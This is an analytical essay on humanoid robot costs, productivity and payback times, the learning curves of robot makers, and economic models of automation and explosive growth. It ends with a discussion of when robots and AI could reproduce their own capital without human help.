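The price of a humanoid depends mostly on its size and purpose. Chinese makers now sell small ones for less than a used car. *人形机器人万元机时代来了* (Fu, 2026) gives the price of Noetix's Bumi, and *宇树科技 IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (Zheng, 2026) lists starting prices for two Unitree models. The figure for UBTECH is average revenue per robot, calculated from sales in *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission).

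| Humanoid | Price | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan ($1,500) | 94 cm, 12 kg |
| Unitree R1 Air | 29,900 yuan ($4,300) | Small |
| Unitree G1 | 85,000 yuan ($12,400) | About 1.3 m |
| UBTECH full-size models, 2025 average | 760,000 yuan ($109,000) | Over 1.6 m |

Prices at the lower end are falling quickly. Unitree cut the starting price of its R1 by a quarter in June, according to Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026). But the models closest to a factory worker in size and strength still cost about what Forethought assumed.

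The Shenzhen company ENGINEAI puts the cost of a general-purpose humanoid that can do practical tasks at under 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000, according to TechNode's *ENGINEAI says general-purpose humanoid robot costs have fallen below RMB100,000* (2026). If such a machine could do a machinist's practical tasks, Binder's $30,000 figure would already be too high.

### How fast and how reliably they work

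UBTECH's Walker S2 was only 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person in January 2026, and only in certain tasks such as stacking boxes and checking quality. Those figures come from Michael Tam, the company's chief brand officer, in The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). They are more believable than most because a seller has little reason to understate its product's performance. UBTECH hopes to reach 80 per cent by 2027.

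BMW's experience is similar. At its plant in South Carolina, a humanoid robot from the American company Figure AI moves parts from containers into trolleys. A BMW logistics executive said in August that such robots were still slower than people, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

Some robots are faster than people at a single repetitive job. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes the G2, a robot that taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts. A worker took about 18 seconds for each part and the robot took as little as 12.9, so at its best it made about 40 per cent more parts an hour. In another trial, at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker.

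One good shift is not much evidence of reliability. If the tasks were independent, a run of 2,283 successes would still be compatible with an average of one error every 760 tasks, or one every two hours and forty minutes at the G2's pace. That error rate might be fine for moving parts between trays, but on a line where one jammed part stops forty machines, the errors could cost more than the robot saves.

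Cloth is harder to handle than aluminium because it slips and stretches. Aitu, a Chinese company that automates sewing, reports that its robots successfully separate pieces of fabric 97 per cent of the time, for one type of product and fabric. Tide News' *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026) reports that one of them took ten seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table at a trade fair in May. At one attempt every ten seconds, a 3 per cent failure rate means a failure about every five and a half minutes. If each failure takes a person half a minute to fix, one person can look after about eleven robots.

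Aitu's chief executive put the robot's efficiency at 20 to 30 per cent of a worker's, but the company estimates that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. Running day and night at a quarter of human speed, it would do roughly the work of one full-time employee. If a garment worker costs $12,000 a year, the robot would have to cost no more than $18,000 over those 18 months, including installation, repairs and supervision. That is possible with hardware as cheap as Unitree's, but even small unexpected costs could delay the payback.

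The number of hours a robot can work is the least documented part of the payback calculation. Humanoid Guide's specification sheet for the *Walker S2* lists two hours of running time per charge. The robot can change its own battery but not its hands, which a person had to swap between tasks. At a Zeekr car plant in Ningbo, Tide News found that the humanoids had all gone back to the laboratory for retuning, and other manufacturers gave the same reason for refusing visits. Unitree warns investors in its prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026), that nobody has tested the battery life and durability of general-purpose robots at scale.

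### Payback with slower robots and ordinary costs

The next table starts from Binder's $30 an hour. Each row keeps the assumptions above it and adds another that is less generous. The 6,000 hours a year leave time for repairs, retuning and days when the line has no work. Half of human speed is the top of UBTECH's range, and the supervisor looks after ten robots, about as many as Aitu's failure rate would allow. Computing costs $1 an hour, roughly what Todd's $10 would fall to after two years of improvement. The $50,000 for installation is a guess that covers safety barriers, software and changes to the line. Xinhua notes that a lack of common interfaces and safety standards makes installation more expensive.

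| Assumption added | $100,000 robot | $30,000 robot |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, every hour of the year, no other costs | 4.6 months | 6 weeks |
| 6,000 hours a year | 6.7 months | 2 months |
| Half of human speed | 13 months | 4 months |
| Maintenance at 33% of the price each year | 21 months | 4.5 months |
| One supervisor, at $30 an hour, for ten robots | 31 months | 5.8 months |
| Computing at $1 an hour | 3 years | 6.4 months |
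| $50,000 of installation | 4.5 years | 17 months |

None of these assumptions is extreme, but together they make the payback time about twelve times as long. The cheap robot would still be a good investment, but the expensive one would need 4.5 years to earn back its cost, which is longer than the three years Todd assumes a robot lasts.

Speed has a disproportionate effect because the robot costs the same to run however little it does. At 30 per cent of human speed, the bottom of UBTECH's range, the $100,000 robot would lose money every year. At the 80 per cent UBTECH hopes for, it would pay for itself in 21 months. A fairly small improvement in software could therefore make a loss-making robot attractive to most factories.

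Wages matter just as much. China makes and uses most of the world's humanoids, and its factory workers earn much less than American ones. If the worker and the supervisor each cost $8 an hour, the $30,000 robot in the last row would take 24 years to pay for itself, or about three years if it worked at full human speed.

A factory gains more from a robot if it can't find workers. Aitu's general manager told Xinhua that garment factories cannot recruit enough people or persuade them to stay. In the lathe factory, a machinist earns $80,000 but accounts for $180,000 of value added, so a robot that filled an empty post would be worth more than the $80,000 saved by replacing a machinist.

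Competition from simpler machines lengthens the time a humanoid takes to pay for itself. If a fixed arm can do a job for $5,000 a year, a humanoid's work on that job is worth only $5,000 a year. Carscoops reports that Ben Armstrong, who directs an industrial research centre at MIT, has called humanoids a possible "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

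### Production ahead of demand

Li (2026) concludes in *China's humanoid robot race* that mass production is ahead of proven demand, and that the industry still has to show its robots work reliably and cheaply enough. Marco Wang of the market research firm Interact Analysis told The Irish Times that most humanoids deployed in China were in government-sponsored research centres. Tam said that manufacturers were rushing to order because they feared falling behind competitors. MERICS's *UBTech* describes the company's partnerships with large technology firms as pilots and concept tests.

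A robot's payback time can lengthen quickly when hire rates fall. In 2025, hiring a humanoid in China could cost up to 10,000 yuan a day, according to Fu. At that rate, a robot bought for 85,000 yuan would have paid for itself in nine days. By May 2026, there were plenty of robots to hire and the rate had fallen to between 800 and 1,500 yuan a day, so the same robot would need two to three and a half months of continuous bookings. Early research models that had cost 300,000 to 800,000 yuan were selling second-hand for 30,000 to 60,000. A buyer who expects a much better model next year has to earn the money back before the old one loses its value.

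Unitree's revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but the company expected year-on-year growth of only 36 to 45 per cent in the first half of 2026. Factory orders may make up for weaker demand elsewhere. The sewing-machine maker Jack has ordered 2,000 humanoids, and the carmaker BYD plans to put more than 20,000 of its own into its factories this year, according to Tide News. If those robots are still working in 2027 and the companies order more, that will be better evidence than any trial so far.

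### Whether robots will follow a learning curve

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this as a fixed percentage fall in cost each time production doubles:

$$C = C_0\,(1 - r)^d$$

*C*₀ is the cost today, *r* is the fall in cost per doubling and *d* is the number of doublings. Economists normally count doublings of all the units ever made, but Todd counts doublings of annual production. Solar energy became about 20 per cent cheaper with each doubling. If robot costs fall at the same rate, ten doublings would reduce the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,700.

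Small changes in *r* make a large difference to the cost after ten doublings. Todd gives a range of 5 to 40 per cent for other industries. At 5 per cent the robot would cost $60,000, and at 40 per cent it would cost $600. Forethought collected estimates of how many doublings it takes to halve a cost, and found 1 to 2.5 for hardware, 2 to 10 for energy and about 3 for the economy as a whole. Todd's 20 per cent would halve the cost every 3.1 doublings. For robots themselves, Forethought found only one estimate, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not publish its data.

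Unitree's accounts allow a rough check on robot prices and costs. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives the number of humanoids Unitree sold in 2023 and 2024, and China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives the total for three years. Dividing the revenue in the prospectus by the number sold gives the average price, and applying the profit margins that Zheng reports to that price gives the average cost.

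| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Average cost to make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | $86,000 | $10,600 |
| 2024 | 410 | $38,000 | $11,700 |
| 2025 | 5,217 | $24,000 | $8,900 |

Over about ten doublings of total sales, the price of Unitree's robots fell by 72 per cent, but their cost fell by only 16 per cent, or less than 2 per cent per doubling. Most of the price cut came out of Unitree's profit margin, which it cannot cut for much longer. Five robots are too few to establish a starting cost, however, and from 2024 to 2025 the cost fell faster, by about 7 per cent per doubling. But Unitree had also moved from a full-size model to smaller ones, which should have lowered the average cost even if the company had learned nothing.

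The cost of Unitree's four-legged robots looks more like Todd's curve. It fell from 22,300 yuan in 2022 to 12,100 in the third quarter of 2025, according to Fu, while the total number sold since the start of 2022 grew from about 2,400 to over 30,000. The cost therefore fell by roughly 15 per cent each time the total number sold doubled.

Some parts of a humanoid may get cheaper faster than others. Robots use only a tiny share of all batteries, cameras and chips, so demand from robots won't make those parts much cheaper. Reducers and force sensors have more room to get cheaper, although a shortage could raise their prices first. Dexterous hands could also raise the cost of a useful robot while the cost of a simple one falls.

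### Why a six-week payback does not double the economy in six weeks

Suppose the lathe factory replaces its ten machinists with ten $30,000 robots that work just as well. The robots cost $300,000 and save $800,000 a year in wages, so before running costs they pay for themselves in four and a half months, even on a 40-hour week. But the factory still makes the same number of lathes. To double output on the same hours, the owners need a second building and ten more machine tools for $4 million, plus ten more robots. This second factory costs $4.3 million and adds $1.8 million of value a year, so it would take 2.4 years to pay for itself, or 2.2 years if the robots were free.

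Real factories have about as much equipment per worker. American manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022, according to official data that Forethought cites (the note misprints trillions as billions). They employed about 12.8 million people, so they had roughly $420,000 of capital per worker, which is fourteen times the price of Binder's robot and four times the price of Forethought's.

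The first robots can avoid the cost of new machines by taking over from people or by running idle machines at night. If the lathe factory's robots worked 140 hours a week and the owners could get enough steel and orders, the second factory would pay for itself in about eight months. Once the existing machines are running day and night, every additional robot needs new machines. The value of each additional robot's work would probably also fall, because today's wage of $30 an hour reflects a shortage of workers. A large supply of robots would lower that wage, just as it lowered the price of hiring a robot.

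The price of a robot also leaves out most of what it costs to expand robot production quickly. Imagine a robot factory that costs $1 billion, lasts ten years and makes 10,000 robots a year. Accountants spread, or amortise, the cost over all 100,000 robots, so each one's price includes $10,000 for the factory. If the number of robots and factories is to double in a year, someone has to pay for a second factory within that year. The first year's 10,000 robots then have to earn $100,000 each for it, ten times as much as the price includes. Forethought expresses this as a multiplier on the cost of factories:

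$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{\text{years over which the factory's cost is spread}}{\text{doubling time of the robots, in years}}$$

A five-month doubling time would raise factory costs 24-fold, so robots could not earn enough to double in number that fast. A two-year doubling time would raise those costs fivefold, but a robot also does nearly five times as much work in two years as in five months. Its earnings would therefore just about cover the higher price, even if the use of factories had accounted for the whole original price. If factories, including those of suppliers, had accounted for only a fifth of the original price, the robots could double in about 13 months. With Binder's cheaper robot, the doubling time would be 13 months if factories had accounted for the whole price and six months if they had accounted for a fifth.

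Building robots faster also costs more. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks. Forethought expects very large extra costs at that speed, but not with a doubling time of two years. It therefore raises its estimate of the doubling time from five months to one or two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less, assuming that half the cost of making a robot is human thinking that AI could do almost for free. That assumption is generous, since parts and materials account for much of the cost.

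The price of robots has a limited effect on how fast a whole economy could grow. In Binder's model of a fully automated economy, with equipment running for its current hours, output could double every 1.2 years. If robots and computing were free, the doubling time would fall only to 1.1 years, and if both were ten times as expensive, it would rise to 2.1 years. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4 per cent of that economy's output, compared with 17 per cent for other machinery and almost 20 per cent for construction.

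## Which tasks still need people, and when robots can build robots without them

In an economy that doubles its output in little more than a year, machines do all the work. If people still had to do a twentieth of the work, output could probably grow about twentyfold before labour ran short again, as long as workers moved to the jobs that machines couldn't do. Economists who forecast much smaller gains use similar arithmetic but expect automation to spread far more slowly. Getting robots to build robots without any human help is a harder goal, because one missing skill anywhere between the mine and the finished robot could stop production.

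### If people still do one task in twenty

Binder argues that a few tasks that machines cannot do would hold growth back only a little, because the people whom machines replace elsewhere could do them. If one task in 20 were left to people, production could reach 20 times its present level before the economy needed more workers.

Suppose a lathe factory employs 100 people, five on each of 20 tasks. Every lathe needs all 20 tasks, and doing more of one never makes up for doing less of another. Economists call such tasks strict complements. Machines then take over 19 of the tasks and can do as much of each as needed. The remaining task is scraping the sliding surfaces to finish them, which skilled workers still do by hand.

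If the 95 displaced workers all become scrapers, the factory has 20 times as many scrapers as before and can make 20 times as many lathes. If none of them do, it makes only as many lathes as before, because the same five scrapers limit production. If they all become scrapers but work half as fast as the original five, it can make 10.5 times as many. AI guidance could help the new scrapers speed up, since it seems to help beginners most.

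The twentieth has to be a share of working time, not of the number of tasks. If scraping had occupied 20 of the 100 workers, production could rise only fivefold, even though scraping would still be one task in 20.

A task that takes little time can also tie up a lot of people if it has to happen in many places. In his debate with Cotra, Lee expects robots to do 99 per cent of many jobs, such as replacing cables on telephone poles or in crawl spaces, with a person on hand for the rest. A technician who is needed for only five minutes a day at a remote mine still has to live nearby, so those five minutes can use up a whole working day. Remote control would reduce this waste, because a technician who could take over a robot at any of fifty mines would spend much less time waiting. People have operated mechanical arms from a distance since the late 1940s, when they began to handle radioactive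 material that way.

Even with everyone in the right job, the factory would need 20 times the machine tools, steel and floor space to make 20 times as many lathes. Binder expects that by the time an economy had grown that much, somebody would have worked out how to automate the last tasks. That is a guess, but such an economy would have far more to spend on the problem. Jobs that people may always want other people to do, such as babysitting or singing, don't affect the argument, because factories and mines can expand without them.

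### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest of production weak links. How much they matter depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. More exactly, it is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Jones and Tonetti apply it to tasks:

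$$Y = \left(\int_0^1 Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

*Y* is total output and *Y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do, adjusted for the task's importance. When σ is zero, tasks are strict complements, as in the lathe factory. When σ is below 1, output stays finite even if machines do an unlimited amount of some tasks. When σ is 1 or above, an unlimited amount of one task is enough to make output unlimited.

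Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.5, in line with typical estimates for capital and labour. They also point out that the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 per cent around 2000 to 3 per cent, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen as it became more plentiful.

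From this they work out how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

$$\text{multiple of today's output} = \left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}$$

Here *s* is the share of total income that those tasks account for today. Suppose σ is 0.5. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of income, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 per cent. If machines took over half of all paid work, or about a third of income, output would rise by 50 per cent. If they took over tasks that account for 95 per cent of income, it would rise twentyfold.

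That matches Binder's figure, but for a different reason. The lathe factory gets its twentyfold gain from moving workers. The formula assumes they stay where they are, but when σ is 0.5, the extra work that machines do partly makes up for the scarcity of human work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculate the gain if workers also move to the remaining tasks. The exponent becomes 1/(1 − σ), so for any elasticity the gain is 20 times as large as if nobody moved.

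| Elasticity of substitution | Output if no workers move | Output if all workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1x | 20x |
| 1/3 | 4.5x | 89x |
| 1/2 | 20x | 400x |

All these figures assume that people still do 5 per cent of tasks and that machines do as much of the rest as anyone could want, so the larger figures are a long way off. If machines did only ten times as much of each automated task as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, whatever the elasticity. The share of tasks left to people also matters a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu find that if people still did 25 per cent of tasks and the elasticity were one third, output would rise only eightfold, even if everyone moved to those tasks.

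### The same arithmetic at different speeds

Jones and Tonetti's formula allows large gains, but they forecast that automation will make output only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and 19 per cent higher by 2060, than if growth had continued at its initial rate. They still consider automation important, estimating that American business would have had no growth in total factor productivity since 1950 if machines had taken over no new tasks after that year. But they treat AI as the latest step in a process that has been going on for more than a century, and they base its future speed on its past speed.

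In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve at the tasks they do about 5 percentage points a year faster than people improve at theirs. Machines also gradually take over more tasks, including some of the research that produces better machines, while new ideas become harder to find. Nobody records what share of tasks machines do, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines took them over. Its answers imply that machines did about a third of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti regard this as the weakest part of their evidence and expect their results to change when they improve it.

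On these estimates, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. At that rate, people's share would take 176 years to fall to a twentieth of what it is now. The pace increases in the model, so the fall would take less time, but still many decades. Binder, by contrast, starts from an AI that can already do nearly everything.

A twentyfold rise in output averages 1.7 per cent a year if it takes 176 years and 35 per cent a year if it takes ten. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will be able to do most of the work, and much less about the effect of the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti modelled one case in which people keep 3 per cent of tasks for ever and another in which machines eventually do everything, and output was almost the same in both for the first 75 years.

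The forecast is much more sensitive to the speed of research. If AI also gave research productivity a one-off 25 per cent boost, output after 20 years would be 22 per cent above the old trend instead of 4 per cent.

The historical pace of automation already looks like a poor guide for office work. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the software industry automated 3.2 per cent of its remaining human tasks each year between 1987 and 2017, a rate that would halve people's share of tasks in about 22 years. By August 2026, according to Binder, researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. Physical work may stay closer to the historical pace for longer, since most humanoid robots are still slower than people and many factories would have to buy new equipment to use them.

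Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth, by which they mean growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. If output rose 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12 per cent a year. They suggest that general-purpose robotics could delay automation if it required a great deal of computation, data and research. But they think the gap between AI's first large economic effects and full automation could plausibly last 30 or 40 years at most. A 10,000-fold rise over 30 years would average 36 per cent a year.

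They also point out that automating tasks at a steady pace would not produce steady growth. Suppose tasks are strict complements, workers always move to the remaining tasks, and machines take over one percentage point of today's human tasks each year. After 50 years, people do half of the tasks and output has doubled. In the 99th year, the human share falls from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and output doubles in that year alone, if there are enough machines. Weak links can therefore keep growth low for decades before it rises very suddenly.

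After considering nine objections, Erdil and Besiroglu judge that, if AGI arrives, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which they define as a probability of 33 to 66 per cent. They consider a probability below 20 per cent unreasonably low.

### Hammond's objections

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that Erdil and Besiroglu rely too heavily on models in which more output funds more AI researchers, whose ideas raise output further. But American research productivity halves about every 13 years, and Hammond expects the returns from adding researchers to shrink towards zero without a major breakthrough. This kind of feedback within one firm also need not extend to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it expands, but its customers eventually tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and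 better ways of making pizza may not help make hamburgers.

These are good reasons to doubt that growth would accelerate without limit. They are weaker objections to Binder's calculation, which uses existing technology and involves no research.

Hammond also argues that production must eventually lead to something people want to buy. If the owners of machines spent all their income on more machines, factories' output would exceed demand and profits would collapse. That could happen eventually, but Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Demand could therefore keep up with at least three doublings of output, if people who lost their jobs still had money to spend.

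The objection about institutions is harder to answer. Erdil and Besiroglu note that China's economy has grown by 10 per cent a year for long periods and by 15 per cent in single years. Hammond replies that China was catching up from a much lower starting point, and doubts that present laws and regulations would work with growth of 30 per cent a year. He still expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a time.

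### What closure means

Partial automation could greatly raise output even if robots still needed people to help build more robots. The lathe factory with 100 scrapers makes 20 times as many lathes as before, but it would stop if the scrapers left, so it has not even reached what Cotra calls adequacy.

Machines can keep reproducing on their own only with complete *closure*, meaning that no step requires human work or outside supplies. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a 1980 summer study by engineers and scientists, contains the first detailed treatment of closure. The participants wanted a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself, because sending construction workers would be expensive and dangerous.

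The mathematician John von Neumann imagined a machine floating in a sea of spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape, picks out the parts it needs, joins them into a second machine and then copies the tape. This shows that there is no logical contradiction in a machine that makes another as complex as itself. But von Neumann's machine starts with ready-made parts. We could also call a robot self-reproducing if it only pushed a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, so the term means little unless we know what the robot starts with.

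The study's section on *Feasibility* therefore sets out four phases in which the robot gets less and less help.

| Phase | What the robot receives | What it has to make |
|---|---|---|
| A | Finished parts and subassemblies | A copy of itself, which must then make another copy |
| B | A wider range of parts | Copies of itself and other useful products |
| C | Metal bars, sheets and ingots | All the parts too, including those of the machines that make parts |
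| D | Ore and soil | The metals, alloys and chemicals as well |

Phase C is much harder than the first two because it requires *parts closure*, which means the system must make every part and tool it uses. If the robot needs a lathe to make its joints, the system also has to make the lathe, the tools that cut the lathe's gears, and so on. Phase D adds *materials closure*, which means extracting every element and preparing every chemical that these processes use. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro's *Self-replicating systems*, the engineering study behind the four phases, proposed a 20-year programme to develop and demonstrate such a system. In 2026, the humanoids that carry boxes around UBTECH's factory in Liuzhou apparently still fall short of phase A, because people and fixed arms assemble the new robots.

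One of the designs starts with a 100-ton "seed" that robots would expand across the lunar surface. It has separate areas for processing chemicals, making parts and assembling machines, while mobile robots dig up soil and pave the ground. Closure also has to include energy. The factory in another design might need gigawatts of power, and a nuclear plant would be too heavy to send and too difficult to copy. The engineers chose solar power, so each factory also has to make solar panels for its copies.

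A system can come close to closure and still depend completely on supplies from outside. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, cites earlier studies which concluded that lunar materials could provide 90 to 96 per cent of a factory's mass. At 96 per cent, 100 tons of supplies from Earth would complete 25 factories of 100 tons each, but at 90 per cent only ten. The one-in-20 argument also applies here, with imported parts in place of human workers. But mass is a misleading measure, because the missing few per cent would probably include computer chips, which weigh very little and are among the hardest things to make.

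On Earth, robot makers don't have to fill these gaps all at once. The world economy already produces every part of a robot, along with the machines that make those parts. To reach closure, robots would only have to take over the human work at each step, and they could do so one job at a time while people did the rest.

### When it pays to make robots with robots

Machines might be able to do every job in robot production and still be too expensive to use for all of them. In *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, Ray and Mookherjee (2021) show that robot production becomes fully automated once machinery is cheap enough compared with human work, provided that robots with plenty of machinery produce more robot work than they use up. They call this condition self-replication.

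Their simplest example has one kind of task in the robot industry:

$$R = \left[\frac{1}{2k} + \frac{1}{2(h + \nu r)}\right]^{-1}$$

The industry produces an amount *R* of robot work using machinery *k*, human work *h* and robot work *r*. One unit of robot work replaces ν units of human work. If no people work in the industry, *h* is zero, and if machinery is also so plentiful that the first term almost vanishes, *R* approaches 2ν*r*. Without people, the industry can therefore produce more robot work than it uses only if ν is greater than one half.

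A hundred hours of robot work can produce at most 80 hours of new robot work when ν is 0.4, however much machinery the industry buys, and at most 150 hours when ν is 0.75.

Robots that only just meet the condition would be very expensive. In the same example, the price of a unit of robot work cannot exceed about 5.8 times the cost of renting a unit of machinery when ν is 1, or about 15 times when ν is 0.75. The limit rises to infinity as ν falls towards one half.

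The threshold of one half comes from the example's assumptions, so it is not a target for real robots. It depends partly on how easily machinery can substitute for work. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.25 instead of 0.5, ν would have to exceed 0.79. If the elasticity were 1 or more, robots could meet the condition no matter how little work each one did, as long as machinery was cheap enough.

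If robots fail the condition, robot production still needs people, and the price of robots can rise along with wages. In the example, nobody then makes robots and long-run growth stops. If robots meet the condition and some households are patient enough to keep saving, income per person grows without limit, even without new inventions. Every industry that keeps growing then approaches full automation. Human wages may also keep rising, but under fairly general assumptions about what people buy, the share of total income that goes to wages shrinks towards zero.

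### When robots replace themselves faster than they wear out

Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, count robots instead of costs. Their threshold for a robot population that can grow through its own work is:

$$\frac{r_A}{\delta_A}\,e^{K_R a} > 1$$

Here *a* is the number of robots in billions, *r*_A is the number of new robots that each existing robot contributes per year, counting work throughout the supply chain, and δ_A is the share of robots that retire each year. *K*_R measures how much more or less productive each robot becomes as the number of robots grows. If the number of robots doesn't affect their productivity, *K*_R is zero, and the robots only have to make new ones faster than old ones retire.

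Suppose there are 100 robots that last five years on average, so 20 retire each year. Making a new one takes two years of one robot's work, from mining the ore to testing the finished machine. If 30 of the 100 robots do this work, they make 15 robots a year. The ratio of robots made to robots retired is 15/20, or 0.75, so unless people also make robots, the population shrinks by 5 per cent a year.

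These robots could cross the threshold without getting better at their work. If 50 of them made robots instead of 30, they would produce 25 a year, and the population would grow by 5 per cent a year and double in about 14 years. If they lasted seven years instead of five, only about 14 would retire each year, just under the 15 that the original 30 could make. A robot population can therefore fall short of the threshold because its owners use most of the robots for other work, or because the robots wear out too soon.

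Larger numbers could also help, for instance if robot makers could run more specialised factories. The strongest positive feedback in the scenarios that Zaccone and colleagues publish is a *K*_R of 0.10. With that value and the original ratio of 0.75, the robots would need human help until their number reached:

$$a = \frac{-\ln 0.75}{0.10} \approx 2.9\ \text{billion}$$

Above that number, they would multiply on their own. But crowding could also make each robot less productive, for example by using up the best ores. If *K*_R were −0.10, even robots that at first built 25 new robots for every 20 that retired would stop increasing at about 2.2 billion.

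Nobody has measured *K*_R or *r*_A, because no robots yet do enough of the work of making robots. While people still do an essential part of that work, *r*_A is also hard to interpret, because we could credit robots with 95 per cent of making a new robot even though they could make none without people.

Robots could cross the threshold before they outnumber people. Zaccone and colleagues start from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025 and assume that ordinary manufacturing will raise the total to a billion by 2050, roughly as Morgan Stanley forecasts. If the same trend continued, there would be about 4 billion humanoids in 2100, compared with 10.2 billion people. If robots also added a net 4 per cent a year to their own numbers from 2050, they would catch up with people in about 2090. In a deliberately extreme scenario, robots start adding to their own numbers in 2035, at about 20 per cent a year,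 and catch up by 2050. All these dates depend on the forecast of a billion humanoids, which is a market scenario.

### Whether AI could keep going without people

Cotra's self-sufficient AI population would need closure for much more than robots. Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that AI systems would first have to keep their power supply running and repair the buildings and chips they depended on. To grow, they would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build new power stations. In the longer term, they would need to find substitutes for scarce materials and survive dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra chose this milestone partly because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves.

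Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years and might exist within five. She told Lee that her ten-year forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software in parallel, and that AI will become much more intelligent overall. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, she defines two stages beyond adequacy. *Parity* is the point at which a sector would lose more by giving up its AI systems than by giving up its people, and *supremacy* is the point at which it would produce more without the people. She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps two years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems would need far less data to learn physical skills, and the remaining work would mainly be building enough robots and deploying AI in enough places.

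Lee thinks the physical part will take much longer. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI never becomes self-sufficient. In their debate in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Lee disagree most about repair, unwritten knowledge and chip factories.

Lee compares robots that soon break down with the human body, which can last for decades and heal its own cuts. Engineers may need a completely different technology to match that. He also expects progress in reliability to be hard to predict. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99 per cent of situations correctly, but it was very hard to tell how long reaching 99.99 per cent would take.

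Robots that often broke down could still be self-sufficient if they could repair each other. If every robot failed once a week and another could fix it in eight hours, repairs would take about a twentieth of all robot time. Lee accepts that a small AI society could get by with robots like that. He also thinks cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the equipment, perhaps by giving it bigger knobs. He doubts whether such robots could serve a whole modern economy, with its thousands of products and remote sites.

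Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the factories, because thousands of technicians know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies would have trained AI systems on this knowledge before then, because automating the technicians' work would be profitable. AI systems might also learn well enough to work out the rest by trial and error.

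Cotra's argument is stronger if automation is gradual, because AI systems could then learn from the technicians while they were still working. Lee's thought experiment is a better guide to what would happen if people vanished before AI had learned their jobs.

They also disagree about how much chip makers would gain from replacing people. Lee suspects that machines already do most of the routine work in a chip factory and that the remaining people are there mainly to fix things. Replacing them would save some wages but might not make the factory produce chips much faster. Cotra expects the larger gain to come from building more factories, since the chip maker TSMC is not expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects from AI companies. Lee agrees that more factories would be very profitable but thinks a shortage of expertise may be what limits how many get built.

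Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, pointed out that chip factories depend on many obscure suppliers whose work may not be worth automating one by one. This problem matters more for closure than for profit. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do these jobs, much as a single language model learned to write code, answer history questions and hold a conversation. In her forecast, she also gives some weight to the possibility that superintelligent AI will invent tiny machines that reproduce more like living cells.

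Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Shipments have more than tripled in a year, but few of those robots work in factories or warehouses. Cotra would also watch how quickly robot hands improve. Above all, she wants someone to map the whole chain of production behind AI and track how many people it still needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today.

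## How fast an automated economy could reproduce its own capital

If machines could do every job between the mine and the finished robot, growth would depend on how quickly all the mines, power stations and factories could together make a second set. With today's American production methods, that would probably take between one and two years, nearer one if the economy burned fossil fuels and nearer two if it ran on solar panels and batteries. Cheaper equipment and more labour-intensive methods might bring the time below a year, but the evidence for that is weaker.

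### An estimate from one ratio

Forethought starts with official figures for 2022, when American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. At that pace, they would produce the value of their own capital in about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6).

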